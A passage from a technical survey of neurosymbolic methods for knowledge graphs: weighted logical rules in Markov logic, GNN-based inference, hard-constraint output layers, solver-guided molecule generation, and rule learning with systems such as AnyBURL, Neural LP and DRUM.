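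In a Markov logic network, a rule can also make its own premise less likely, as the fuzzy losses did. Suppose parent(Ann, Ben) is missing from the graph. Four worlds are then possible, and the rule fails only in the one where Ann is Ben's parent and Carl is not his uncle. Without the rule, uncle(Carl, Ben) and parent(Ann, Ben) would each have a probability of 0.5. With it, the probability of uncle(Carl, Ben) rises to 0.62 and that of parent(Ann, Ben) falls to 0.38.

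### Why exact inference is out of reach

Z is hard to compute because it has one term for every world. In *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built artificial family graphs with 22 handwritten rules. The smallest graph has 62 people, 187 recorded facts and about 50,000 possible facts, so Z has about 2^50,000 terms, a number with some 15,000 digits. The uncle rule alone would have 62³ = 238,328 groundings on this graph, and the 22 rules together have about 550,000. With 266 people, the rules have 39 million groundings.

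Older methods approximate the answer, for example by sampling worlds at random, but they still work on the network of all groundings. The standard sampler stayed within the memory limit and the 24-hour time limit only on the smallest family graph.

### A neural model that proposes missing facts

Qu and Tang (2019), in *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning*, replaced the full distribution over worlds with a simpler one, Q, which gives each missing fact its own independent probability. In their system, pLogicNet, a knowledge graph embedding computes these probabilities. Training raises a lower bound on the probability of the recorded facts:

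$$\log P(O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log P(O,H) - \log Q(H)\big]$$

O stands for the recorded facts and H for the missing ones. The two sides are equal when Q matches the true probabilities of the missing facts, given the recorded ones. This method, variational expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between two steps.

In the E-step, the rule weights stay fixed and the embedding model learns from the rules. The program considers only missing facts that some rule derives from recorded facts, and it computes each one's probability as in the 0.82 example. If a grounding contains another missing fact, the program randomly marks that fact true or false, using the embedding model's probability that it is true. Candidates whose probability passes a threshold become positive training examples for the embedding model, along with the recorded facts. The other candidates become negative examples.

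In the M-step, the embedding model stays fixed and the program re-estimates the rule weights. To avoid computing the normalizing constant Z, it computes each fact's probability given only the facts that share a grounding with it. For each conclusion a rule draws, the rule's weight changes in proportion to y − p, where p is the probability the rules give that conclusion. The value of y is 1 if the conclusion is a recorded fact, and otherwise the probability the embedding model gives it.

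In the family graph, the uncle rule's body matches 50 pairs, 40 of them recorded uncles. If only these conclusions count and no other rule reaches them, the weight settles at the value that makes p equal the average of y. If the embedding model gives all ten missing facts a probability of 0, p is 0.8 and the weight is 1.39. If it gives them an average probability of 0.6, p is 0.92 and the weight is 2.44. The recorded facts only limit p to between 0.8 and 1, and the embedding model's estimates determine where it falls in that range. The procedure is partly circular, though, because the embedding model has just trained on the rule's conclusions.

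### What pLogicNet gained

Qu and Tang searched the training graph for simple rules of four kinds, such as "if x is y's husband, y is x's wife." They used the embedding model TransE, which represents a relation as a shift from the first entity's vector to the second's. The table gives mean reciprocal rank.

| Dataset | Markov logic alone | TransE alone | TransE trained with rules | The same, plus rule scores at prediction |
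|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 0.321 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.844 |
| WN18 | 0.657 | 0.772 | 0.832 | 0.945 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.098 | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.332 |
| WN18RR | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.230 | 0.441 |

Markov logic alone does badly partly because many missing facts don't follow from any rule. The gains on FB15k are large because many of its relations duplicate or reverse each other. Rules for reversed relations alone raised TransE's score from 0.730 to 0.813. FB15k-237 leaves out most such relations, and the rules added only 0.006 there.

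The jump on WN18RR probably reflects a weakness of TransE. If a relation runs both ways, as "is married to" does, the shift that represents it must be zero, so TransE ranks the entity in the question as its own best answer. TransE ranked the correct answer first only 1.3% of the time but in the top three 40.1% of the time. A rule that reverses the relation fixes this if the rule's score is included at prediction. With ComplEx, an embedding that does not have this problem, adding the rule scores at prediction raised the result only from 0.471 to 0.475.

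Training settled within two or three rounds. On FB15k, the number of facts the rules proposed as positive examples grew from 64,929 in the first round to 76,268 in the third, and the share that were correct stayed at 79%.

### Why a GNN alone was not enough

Unlike an embedding table, a GNN doesn't need more weights as the number of entities grows, so Zhang and colleagues tried using one to propose missing facts. They ran it on the knowledge graph, which is far smaller than the network of groundings.

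In an example with four people, A is a friend of E but not of F, and B is a friend of F but not of E. The only rule is that people like their friends. With a weight of 1.5, the probability that A likes E is 0.82. The rule doesn't apply to B and E because they aren't friends, so the probability that B likes E is 0.5. But A and B each have one friend and one non-friend, so a GNN gives them the same vector and must assign the same probability to A liking E and B liking E. For the same reason, the R-GCN could not tell Carl's nephew from a child in another family.

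In *Can Graph Neural Networks Help Logic Reasoning?* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the rules. Without rules, a GNN that runs on only the recorded facts distinguishes entities just as well as one that runs on a huge graph that also includes every missing fact, marked "unknown". With rules, the GNN must make far more distinctions. Two missing facts have the same probability under every possible set of weighted rules only if the graph has a symmetry that maps the entities of one fact onto those of the other. A plain GNN can distinguish no more than colour refinement can, and colour refinement cannot detect such symmetries in general.

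Their system, ExpressGNN, therefore joins a vector from the GNN with a learned vector specific to each entity. A small network turns the joined vectors of two entities into the probability of a fact. Marking the source entity, as NBFNet later did, would also solve the four-person example without vectors tied to particular people.

Zhang and colleagues measured what each part contributes on Cora, which here is a task of finding duplicate bibliography records and not the citation graph of the same name. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. These are averages over five subsets:

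| Numbers per entity | Score |
|---|---|
| 64 from the GNN | 0.52 |
| 64 learned | 0.58 |
| 64 from the GNN, 4 learned | 0.60 |
| 128 learned | 0.63 |
| 64 from the GNN, 64 learned | 0.64 |

Once each entity has enough learned numbers, the GNN adds very little accuracy. But a model with a GNN needs fewer parameters, since 4 learned numbers per entity with a GNN did slightly better than 64 without one.

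### Speed and accuracy against older inference methods

Zhang and colleagues fixed all rule weights at 1 and compared ExpressGNN with earlier inference methods for Markov logic. The tasks were to infer people's sex in the family graphs and to find who advises whom in five groups of a university computer science department. A dash means the method ran out of memory or time.

| Method | Family, 62 people | Family, 266 people | University, five groups | Minutes per university group |
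|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | 0.53 | – | – | over 24 hours |
| Belief propagation | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 37–457 |
| MC-SAT (a faster sampler) | 0.54 | – | 0.02–0.06 | 14–196 |
| Hinge-loss Markov random field | 1.00 | – | 0.02–0.06 | 18–178 |
| ExpressGNN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.06–0.19 | 5–20 |

ExpressGNN was much faster, and it was the only method that was both accurate and able to handle the largest family graph. Its scores on the university data were the best in the table but still poor. These tests used the open-world assumption. When Zhang and colleagues let the older methods treat unrecorded facts as false, except for the relation in question, the hinge-loss method reached 0.06 to 0.27 on the university data and averaged 0.68 on Cora, above ExpressGNN's open-world 0.64. Much of ExpressGNN's advantage therefore depends on the open-world setting, and an older method may be better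 for a nearly complete graph.

### Link prediction with few labels

Zhang and colleagues split the FB15k-237 training data into about 204,000 facts that every model received and 68,000 facts that served as training labels. They then varied the share of these labels used in training. ExpressGNN also had 509 mined rules. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct answer ranked in the top ten.

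| Share of labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE (embeddings only) | 42.6 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 53.1 |
| ExpressGNN | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 60.8 |

Markov logic alone reached 16.0% with all the labels. With the same labels, learning the rule weights instead of fixing them also raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.34 for RotatE. In a harder test, where no relation in the test set appeared in the training labels, ExpressGNN ranked the correct answer in the top ten 29.6% of the time, and no rival did so more than 2.7% of the time.

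Chen, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning on Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, left ExpressGNN out of their link prediction tests because its training queries the test data. ExpressGNN's link prediction scores therefore can't be compared fairly with those of RotatE, which trains without the test questions, and they don't establish how much the rules added. This matters less for the family and university tests, where every method calculates probabilities for a given set of questions without seeing the answers.

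### Two successors

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the EM procedure but changes the function that scores a fact. Its method, NPLL, multiplies the two entities' vectors together using a table of weights for each relation, adds a weighted sum of the same vectors, and passes the result through a small output layer. The paper compares a version that uses ExpressGNN's kind of GNN with one that uses a plain embedding layer. The plain version scored higher on three of four datasets and tied on the fourth. On FB15k-237, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.622 with about a quarter of ExpressGNN's parameters, compared with 0.544 for the GNN version and 0.489 for ExpressGNN.

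Those numbers are hard to trust. NBFNet scored 0.415 on the same dataset, and on WN18RR plain NPLL scored 0.767 with just 33 rules, against NBFNet's 0.551. NPLL closely follows ExpressGNN's training procedure and data split, so its scores may have the same problem. Until someone reruns NPLL without access to the test questions, the safest finding is that the GNN did not help when its two versions were compared.

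Chen and colleagues changed the logic instead. Their system, DiffLogic, uses probabilistic soft logic, a version of Markov logic with fuzzy truth values. Each grounding has a distance from being satisfied. If brother(Carl, Ann) has the value 0.9, parent(Ann, Ben) 0.8 and uncle(Carl, Ben) 0.3, the distance is

$$d = \max(0.9 + 0.8 - 1 - 0.3,\; 0) = 0.4$$

This is 1 minus the rule's truth value in Łukasiewicz logic, so training the embeddings amounts to adding a fuzzy penalty to the loss. Unlike the earlier methods with fuzzy losses, this one re-estimates each rule's weight in a second step. The penalty's gradient reaches the entity vectors directly, whereas pLogicNet first turns each probability into a yes-or-no example.

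DiffLogic also avoids most groundings. If one premise has a value near 0, the distance is 0 and the grounding has no effect. The program therefore applies the rules to the recorded facts for about three rounds, as a Datalog program would, and keeps only the groundings it finds. On the family graphs, this needed 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer groundings than ExpressGNN or ordinary probabilistic soft logic. On YAGO3-10, the largest graph in the tests, it took 3.2 seconds.

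The table gives mean reciprocal rank. pLogicNet builds on TransE and DiffLogic on RotatE, so each column should be compared with its own base model.

| Dataset | TransE | pLogicNet | RotatE | DiffLogic, embeddings only | DiffLogic, with rule scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx, small | 0.353 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.445 | 0.458 |
| CoDEx, medium | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.325 | 0.335 | 0.343 |
| CoDEx, large | 0.308 | 0.270 | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.337 |
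| WN18RR | 0.218 | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.436 | 0.387 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.513 |

pLogicNet did worse than TransE alone on four of the five graphs. Chen and colleagues explain the drop on the larger ones by the facts the rules proposed as positive examples, most of which were false. DiffLogic improved on RotatE everywhere, by 0.018 to 0.037. That is a steady gain but a small one, and NBFNet does better on WN18RR without anyone supplying rules.

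Rules helped much more when the training data contained no examples of them. Chen and colleagues chose seven rules with confidence above 0.95 on WN18 and removed every fact that illustrated them from the training graph. RotatE then scored 0.579, while DiffLogic, with the seven rules, scored 0.954. Restoring 10% of the removed facts raised RotatE's score to 0.890, so the embeddings could learn most of what the rules supplied from that fraction of the examples. Restoring all the removed facts raised it to 0.944.

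### Fewer rules, with their overlaps modelled

Some systems use no neural model and predict from mined rules alone, which takes many rules. On UMLS, a small medical graph, the rule miner AnyBURL needed 20,000 rules for its best result, and 7,062 of them never contributed to a prediction. The usual way to shorten such a list is to keep the highest-confidence rules, but this ignores overlap between them.

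In *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025) learn which rules tend to predict the same facts. They record which rules are active for each training fact, meaning that they predict it, and fit a joint distribution over these records. They represent the distribution as a probabilistic circuit, a network of weighted sums and products that gives the exact probability of any combination of rules in time proportional to the circuit's size. Suppose two rules are active for the same half of the facts. A circuit that sums two equally weighted branches, one with both rules active and one with neither, gives the correct probability of 0.5 that both are active. Treating the rules as independent would give 0.25.

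The program then ranks rules by their probability of being active and keeps the top ones. A predicted fact gets at least the probability of the most probable rule that implies it. A second version computes the fact's probability exactly from the circuit. With that version, 1,000 rules matched the top-ten score of AnyBURL's 20,000 rules on UMLS (0.964) and the small CoDEx graph (0.426). Across eight datasets, the method used 70–96% fewer rules and kept 91% of the best score on average. On FB15k-237, it kept 87% with 85% fewer rules.

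Patil and colleagues also report scores 31 times higher than those of a confidence-ranked list of the same length, but that list is a weak baseline. Its first 500 rules scored zero on WN18. A rule that applies to very few facts can easily reach high confidence, so some of the gain may come from preferring rules that apply often. Using groups of rules instead of single ones gave worse rankings on Nations, a small graph of relations between countries, which also suggests that modelling the overlaps is not the main source of the gain. The circuit learns only from correct predictions, so it does not account for a rule's mistakes. On five of the datasets, a minimum confidence of 50–70% for the input rules filters out error-prone rules instead.

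The experiments did not use a neural network. Patil and colleagues suggest neurosymbolic systems as a next use, where a shorter rule list would leave fewer groundings to process during training.

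## Guaranteeing that every output obeys a rule

A weighted rule makes violations less likely but cannot exclude them. That is acceptable for guessing missing facts, but some systems need hard rules, which no output may break. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends combinations of medicines, where a single forbidden pair can harm a patient.

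### Why a loss or a correction layer leaves exceptions

A penalty in the loss applies only during training, so nothing checks new outputs. A correction layer like KENN adjusts every output, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the rule is that nothing is both a person and a university, the rule's weight is 1, and the network gives a node a score of 5 for each. KENN splits a total change of 1 between the two scores, so each drops to 4.5 and each probability drops only from 0.993 to 0.989. A larger weight would fix this node, but a node with higher scores could still break the rule.

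*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that had to find the lowest-weight route across 12 × 12 maps from the game Warcraft II by marking each square as on or off the route. Only 56.9% of its outputs formed a connected path. Training with the semantic loss, which penalizes the probability of breaking the rule, raised this to 61.2%.

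### Putting probability only on allowed combinations

Suppose every entity in a knowledge graph is exactly one of a person, a university or a city. A GNN gives one node independent probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for these labels. Three yes-or-no labels have eight combinations, and the rule allows three of them:

| Combination | Probability | After renormalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | 0.69 |
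| University only | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 0.20 |
| City only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 | 0.11 |
| No label, or more than one | 0.512 | 0 |

The allowed combinations carry 0.488 of the probability. The semantic loss would push this number up during training. A semantic probabilistic layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and divides the rest by 0.488:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)$$

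Here q is the network's probability for the combination y, and c is 1 if y obeys the rule for input x and 0 if it does not. Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations. For an "exactly one" rule, the formula gives the same result as softmax, the function that ordinary classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The formula is useful for rules that have no ready-made function, such as "the marked squares form a path".

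A map of 144 squares has about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of labels, so no program can list them all. Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of sums and products that computes c, and use a second circuit for q. If the two circuits split the labels in compatible ways, a program can compute Z in time proportional to the product of their sizes. The circuit for q can also mix several sets of independent probabilities. This helps when there are good routes on both sides of a lake, because whether a route uses one square then depends on which others it uses.

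| Output layer | Valid path | Exactly the right path | Squares right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent squares | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Independent squares, semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The layer always produced a valid path, but 21.8% of the time it was not the minimum-weight path. The layer also labelled slightly fewer squares correctly, because a different valid path can differ from the correct one on many squares. Scoring each label separately therefore ranks the network with broken paths higher.

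Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, guarantee that outputs obey rules about numbers as well as labels. They write the rule as a list of alternatives and give the network one output branch for each. If the rule is "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2" and the raw output is 0.5, one branch replaces negative numbers with zero and adds 2, which gives 2.5. The other replaces positive numbers with zero and subtracts 2, which gives −2. Each branch obeys the rule whatever the raw output is, and the network learns which branch to use. In a test with images in 100 classes, the rule was that each prediction must clearly favour one group of related classes, such as trees. MultiplexNet always obeyed it, compared with 85.8% of the time for a network trained with a loss penalty and 83.8% for a plain network. It was more accurate than the plain network on groups (85.4% against 84.0%) but slightly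 less accurate on single classes (74.4% against 75.0%).

The list of alternatives can grow exponentially. A rule that requires at least one label from each of 20 pairs has 2²⁰ alternatives, or about a million. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their path task would need trillions. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) adds that MultiplexNet cannot represent rules that depend on the input. This is a serious limit for graphs, where a rule such as "papers that cite each other share a topic" depends on the citations in the input.

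### Repairing the network's output

A solver can instead correct an output after the network has produced it. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) replaces an invalid output with the nearest valid one. For yes-or-no labels, this is the valid output that needs the fewest changes. A MaxSAT solver, which searches for the best assignment that satisfies a set of logical conditions, finds it exactly. The method works on any trained network.

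Counting changes ignores how confident the network was. If the probabilities in the earlier example were 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 would label the node both a person and a university. Removing either label takes one change, so the solver rates both fixes equally. Renormalizing gives "person" a probability of 0.50 and "university" 0.41.

Gradients do not normally pass through a solver, so people often use one only after training, and the network does not learn from the solver's corrections. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes one exception, NESTER, which passes the network's outputs to a constraint program and still trains the whole system by backpropagation.

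CASPER replaces the solver with a differentiable formula. In an example from Konathala and colleagues, a network gives three colours probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the rule requires the first colour. CASPER averages the two larger probabilities, then adds a small margin to the first colour and subtracts it from the second, which gives 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. The required colour now has the highest probability, and the third colour's probability is unchanged.

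When a rule links several choices, CASPER makes them one at a time, each time taking the most probable value that is still allowed. Before training, a program works out which early choices would leave no valid option later and derives rules that forbid them. For example, if big shapes must be circles and red shapes must be squares, it derives the rule "no shape is both big and red". The result is always valid, but an early choice can force an improbable one later, so the combination as a whole may not be the most probable.

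CASPER is much faster than exact methods. On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, the exact methods ran out of time and the approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, while every path from CASPER was valid. CASPER also solved 66% of Sudoku boards, against 25% for the best competing method that could handle problems of this size.

### Rules for whole generated graphs

These procedures all correct a fixed list of outputs. A model that generates a graph must also decide which nodes and edges exist. Many such models use diffusion, starting from a random graph and removing the noise in small steps. *Logic-Guided Graph Denoising Diffusion Models* (Cognolato, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) steers each step with the gradient of a fuzzy rule, without retraining the model. On most datasets, more than 95% of the generated knowledge graphs were valid, but the method does not guarantee that any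 particular graph is valid. An exact version would have to renormalize over all valid graphs, a counting problem with no known efficient algorithm.

*From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes PRODIGY, which moves the unfinished graph towards the allowed set at every step. Another method, ConStruct, keeps the graph inside the allowed set from start to finish. According to Cognolato and colleagues, ConStruct handles only properties that still hold after deleting or merging parts of the graph, which includes having no cycles but excludes containing a nitro group.

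### Assembling a molecule from proposed pieces

In *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present Neuro-Symbolic Graph Generative Modeling (NSGGM), a system in which a neural network proposes pieces of a molecule and a solver joins them.

A program first cuts the training molecules into rings and small branching pieces. For each atom in a piece, it records the bonds that led out of the piece in the original molecule. To generate a molecule, the network produces a sequence of these pieces and predicts which earlier piece each one should attach to, and whether the two should share an atom or a bond.

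An SMT solver, which extends a logical solver to handle arithmetic conditions, then decides how to join the pieces. Each pair of atoms that could merge gets a yes-or-no variable. The hard rules require that merged atoms be the same element, that atoms in the same piece not merge with each other, that no atom have too many bonds, that shared bonds match, and that the molecule be connected. The network's predictions about attachment are soft rules, which the solver follows where the hard rules permit.

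In decalin, for example, two carbon rings share a bond. Each atom has two bonds within each ring it belongs to, and the solver counts the shared bond only once, so each junction atom has 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 bonds. Carbon allows four, so the merge is valid. If three rings met at one atom and shared no bonds, that atom would have six bonds and the solver would reject the merge.

A user can add rules about which chemical groups appear, such as "a quinoline ring and a trifluoromethyl group, but no nitro group", without retraining the network. If the solver finds a solution, anyone can check it against the rules. If no solution exists, the solver returns a set of conflicting conditions. This shows only that the proposed pieces cannot satisfy the rules, and a new proposal might succeed.

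### Results without and with user rules

Without user rules, every molecule that NSGGM generated was chemically valid on three standard datasets. Other systems that build molecules from pieces also reached 100%. For closeness to real molecules, where 100 is a perfect match, NSGGM scored 86.1 on GuacaMol, 82.3 on MOSES and 94.7 on QM9, while the best rivals scored 91.3, 85.2 and 95.3. The network matters for this realism. When Geng and colleagues dropped the connectivity rule and removed the network's predictions about which piece to attach to, the GuacaMol score fell to 49.2 and 62.5% of the molecules came out in disconnected parts.

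To test user rules, Geng and colleagues built MolSAT, 13 tasks that combine conditions on 12 chemical groups. They sorted the tasks into three groups by whether at least 0.5%, some but less than 0.5%, or none of the GuacaMol training molecules satisfied the rule. The table shows the percentage of NSGGM's attempts that succeeded.

| Type of rule | 0.5% or more | Fewer | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required groups, forbidden groups | 98.9 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
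| A required ring, plus one of several groups | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.1 |
| Mixtures of either-or and if-then rules | 96.7 | 99.7 and 96.0 | 63.9 |
| Two either-or choices that depend on each other | 99.6 | 98.9 | 85.6 |

In the hardest task, the molecule had to contain three different rings and exactly one of two pairs of groups, either nitro with nitrile or sulfonamide with trifluoromethyl.

The comparison systems, MoLeR and GenMol, are neural generators that cannot take logical rules as input. Geng and colleagues started them from training molecules that satisfied the rule, let them generate up to a million molecules and discarded the ones that broke the rule. On the easiest task of the second type, 23.0% of MoLeR's molecules and 51.0% of GenMol's satisfied the rule. On the four tasks with no training examples, neither system produced any valid molecules.

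That failure shows the limits of generating and filtering, but it is weaker evidence of how well the baselines could do with better guidance. The training set of about 1.27 million molecules contains no satisfying ones, so the baselines had no suitable starting point. A model that imitates the set closely would also be unlikely to produce a satisfying molecule in a million attempts. NSGGM has an advantage because its solver does not need examples of the finished combination.

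### What exact solving costs

Geng and colleagues estimate that solving time grows roughly as the 1.4 power of the number of atom pairs that could merge, so doubling that number makes solving take about 2.7 times as long. This is much slower than the exponential growth possible in the worst case. Without user rules, the median solving time was 3 milliseconds for molecules of two to five pieces and 546 milliseconds for those of more than 20.

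User rules add a large fixed amount to the solver's running time. The median call took 41 milliseconds with about 150 possible merges and no user rules, and 692 milliseconds with about 164 possible merges and a simple user rule. On the slowest task the median was 5.1 seconds, and the solver gave up on some calls at the 30-second limit. Counting failed attempts, NSGGM needed 0.5 to 4.9 seconds per valid molecule on tasks with training examples and 4.6 to 8.9 seconds on those without. GenMol needed less than 0.1 seconds on the tasks it could do, but it ran on a graphics processor, while NSGGM's solver worked on one molecule at a time.

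### What a guarantee does not cover

A hard rule applies even when it is wrong. Hoernle and colleagues give the example that dogs have four legs, which fails for a photograph that shows only the dog's head. The "exactly one" rule has the same problem if the list of types is incomplete. Suppose the node is a river, and the GNN correctly gives "person" a probability of 0.01 and "university" and "city" 0.001 each. After renormalizing, "person" has a probability of 0.83. The only sign of the error is that Z, the total probability of the allowed combinations before renormalizing, is just 0.012. A system that uses such a layer should record Z and flag outputs where it is very small.

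Rules can contradict each other on some inputs, leaving those inputs with no valid output. Suppose we add two more rules, that anything with students is a university and that anything with a mayor is a city. An entity recorded as having both, perhaps because someone merged the records of a university and its city, has no allowed label. Z is then zero, so the formula divides by zero. A test on typical data can miss such inputs. Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver to check in advance that every possible input has at least one valid output.

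The guarantee also covers only the rule as encoded. In NSGGM, "no pyridine" forbids only the piece the program designates as pyridine, so a pyridine ring could still appear elsewhere, for example as part of a quinoline. This may explain why, on one task, the solver found a solution in every call of one run, but only 96.0% of attempts in a separate run passed the final check on the whole molecule.

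### When enforcing the rules helps accuracy

The number of rules affects how much a guarantee improves accuracy. To study this, Buleshnyi and colleagues built NeSySy, which generates random rules and data that obey them. In their main test, a small network predicted 15 yes-or-no outputs from ten numbers, and each rule required at least one of three conditions to hold. The task was hardest at about two rules per output. With fewer rules, almost any combination of outputs was valid, and with many more, so few were valid that the right one was easy to guess.

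They compared three additions to the network. CCN+ is a layer that guarantees valid outputs by correcting them one at a time in a fixed order. Solver repair finds the nearest valid combination of outputs. A sequential model predicts each output from the ones before it and never receives the rules. The accuracy columns show the change in percentage points from the plain network.

| Rules per output | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
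|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The sequential model was the most accurate because it could learn from the data how the outputs depend on one another. It broke no rules in the test results at the bottom of the table, but it could still break them on other inputs, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair. The rules helped less when there was more training data. At two rules per output, solver repair added 6.1 points with 400 examples and 1.7 with 16,000.

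With numerical outputs, the solver reduced the plain network's error by 3% to 5%. A correction layer called DRL increased that error by 38% at two rules per output. With more rules per output, the program that prepares the layer ran out of time.

The tests used small networks on artificial data without graphs, and did not include semantic probabilistic layers or CASPER. CASPER also fixes its outputs one at a time, so it may have the same trouble with accuracy as CCN+, even though its outputs are always valid.

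## Learning rules from the graph

The methods that weight or enforce rules need a list of rules to start from. When nobody has written one, a program can learn it from the graph's facts, but the number of candidate rules is large. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, so 237³, or about 13 million, chains of three relations could form the body of a rule for any one conclusion. Some programs search through the candidates, some represent the choice of rules as numbers that training can adjust, and some train a neural network to propose rules.

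### Searching for rules

AMIE, the rule miner of Galárraga and colleagues, starts from a conclusion and adds one condition at a time. From "→ uncle(x, z)" it can add brother(x, y), which brings in a new variable, and then parent(y, z), which connects two variables the rule already has. It can also add a condition about a particular entity, such as livesIn(x, Paris). AMIE outputs a rule only if every variable occurs at least twice and the rule has a higher confidence than the shorter rule it grew from. It drops any rule that accounts for less than 1% of the known uncle facts. No longer rule that would have met this threshold is lost, because adding a condition cannot increase the number of known facts a rule accounts for.

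AnyBURL starts from a known fact such as uncle(Carl, Ben), walks at random through the graph from Carl to Ben, and replaces the names on the path with variables. The walk through Ann gives the uncle rule. AnyBURL can also keep a name, as in "whoever lives in the Netherlands speaks Dutch", but such rules don't carry over to a graph with other entities. It estimates a rule's confidence by sampling matches of the body and checking how often the rule's conclusion is a known fact. As it runs, it spends more time on the kinds and lengths of path that have given good rules. To answer a question, it scores each candidate by the highest confidence among the rules that predict it.

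A user can stop AnyBURL at any time, but a long run can leave millions of rules, which makes every query slow to answer and is too many for a person to review. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) compares two remedies on eight standard graphs. One runs AnyBURL for the full time and then discards most of the rules, and the other stops the run early enough to end up with a similar number. Stopping early also saves learning time, but it keeps only the rules that the random walks happened to find first.

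To prune the rules, Eiter and colleagues try ranking them by support, standard confidence and confidence under the partial completeness assumption. Ranking all the rules together can leave some relations with none, and questions about those relations then get no answer. Their fourth criterion therefore divides the places among relations with the D'Hondt method, which some parliaments use to allocate seats, counting each relation's facts in the validation set as its votes. If "uncle" has 60 votes, "employer" 30 and "capital" 10, a budget of ten rules gives them six, three and one. Each relation fills its places with its highest-support rules. The choice of criterion matters a great deal, since Patil and colleagues found that a short list ranked by confidence alone predicts badly.

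### Rules as products of matrices

Neural LP, which Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in 2017, replaces the yes-or-no choice of each relation with a weight. It writes every relation as a matrix with a 1 in row x and column y if the graph contains the fact r(x, y). In the family graph with Paul, and with the entities in the order Carl, Ann, Paul, Ben, the uncle rule is the product of two matrices:

$$
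\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{M_{brother}}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{M_{parent}}
=
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The only 1 in the result is in Carl's row and Ben's column. In general, each entry counts the paths that follow the two relations in order. To learn which relations to use, Neural LP puts a weighted mixture of all the matrices at each step:

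$$\text{score}(x,z) = \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} a_{t,k}\, M_k\Big]_{x,z}$$

Here a_{t,k} is the attention weight on relation k at step t, and the weights at each step add up to 1. A small recurrent network computes them from the relation in the question. Suppose that for "uncle" the weights are 0.9 on brother and 0.1 on friend at step 1, and 0.9 on parent and 0.1 on wife at step 2. Starting from Carl, step 1 gives Ann a score of 0.9 and Paul 0.1. Step 2 gives Ben 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90 and Paul 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Training adjusts the weights to raise the scores of known answers. Multiplying the weights along a chain then gives the chain's strength as a rule, which is 0.81 for "brother, parent" and 0.09 for "friend, parent".

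This breaks down when a relation has two good rules. Somebody's uncle may be a parent's brother or an aunt's husband. To cover both cases, Neural LP has to split its attention at step 1 between brother and husband, and at step 2 between parent and aunt. With equal weights, it gives four chains the same strength:

| Chain | Strength | Whom it finds |
|---|---|---|
| brother, parent | 0.25 | an uncle |
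| husband, aunt | 0.25 | an uncle by marriage |
| brother, aunt | 0.25 | an uncle, or the father |
| husband, parent | 0.25 | the father or stepfather |

No other weights solve the problem. The product of the two good chains' strengths always equals the product of the two bad chains' strengths, because both products contain the same four weights. At least one bad chain is therefore at least as strong as the weaker good one.

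DRUM, by Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), corrects this by adding up several products, each with its own weights:

$$\text{score}(x,z) = \Big[\sum_{l=1}^{L}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} a^{(l)}_{t,k}\, M_k\Big]_{x,z}$$

One product can now put all its weight on "brother, parent" and another on "husband, aunt", so the bad chains "brother, aunt" and "husband, parent" get no weight. DRUM also includes an identity matrix, which leaves every entity where it is, so a product of three steps can represent a rule with two steps.

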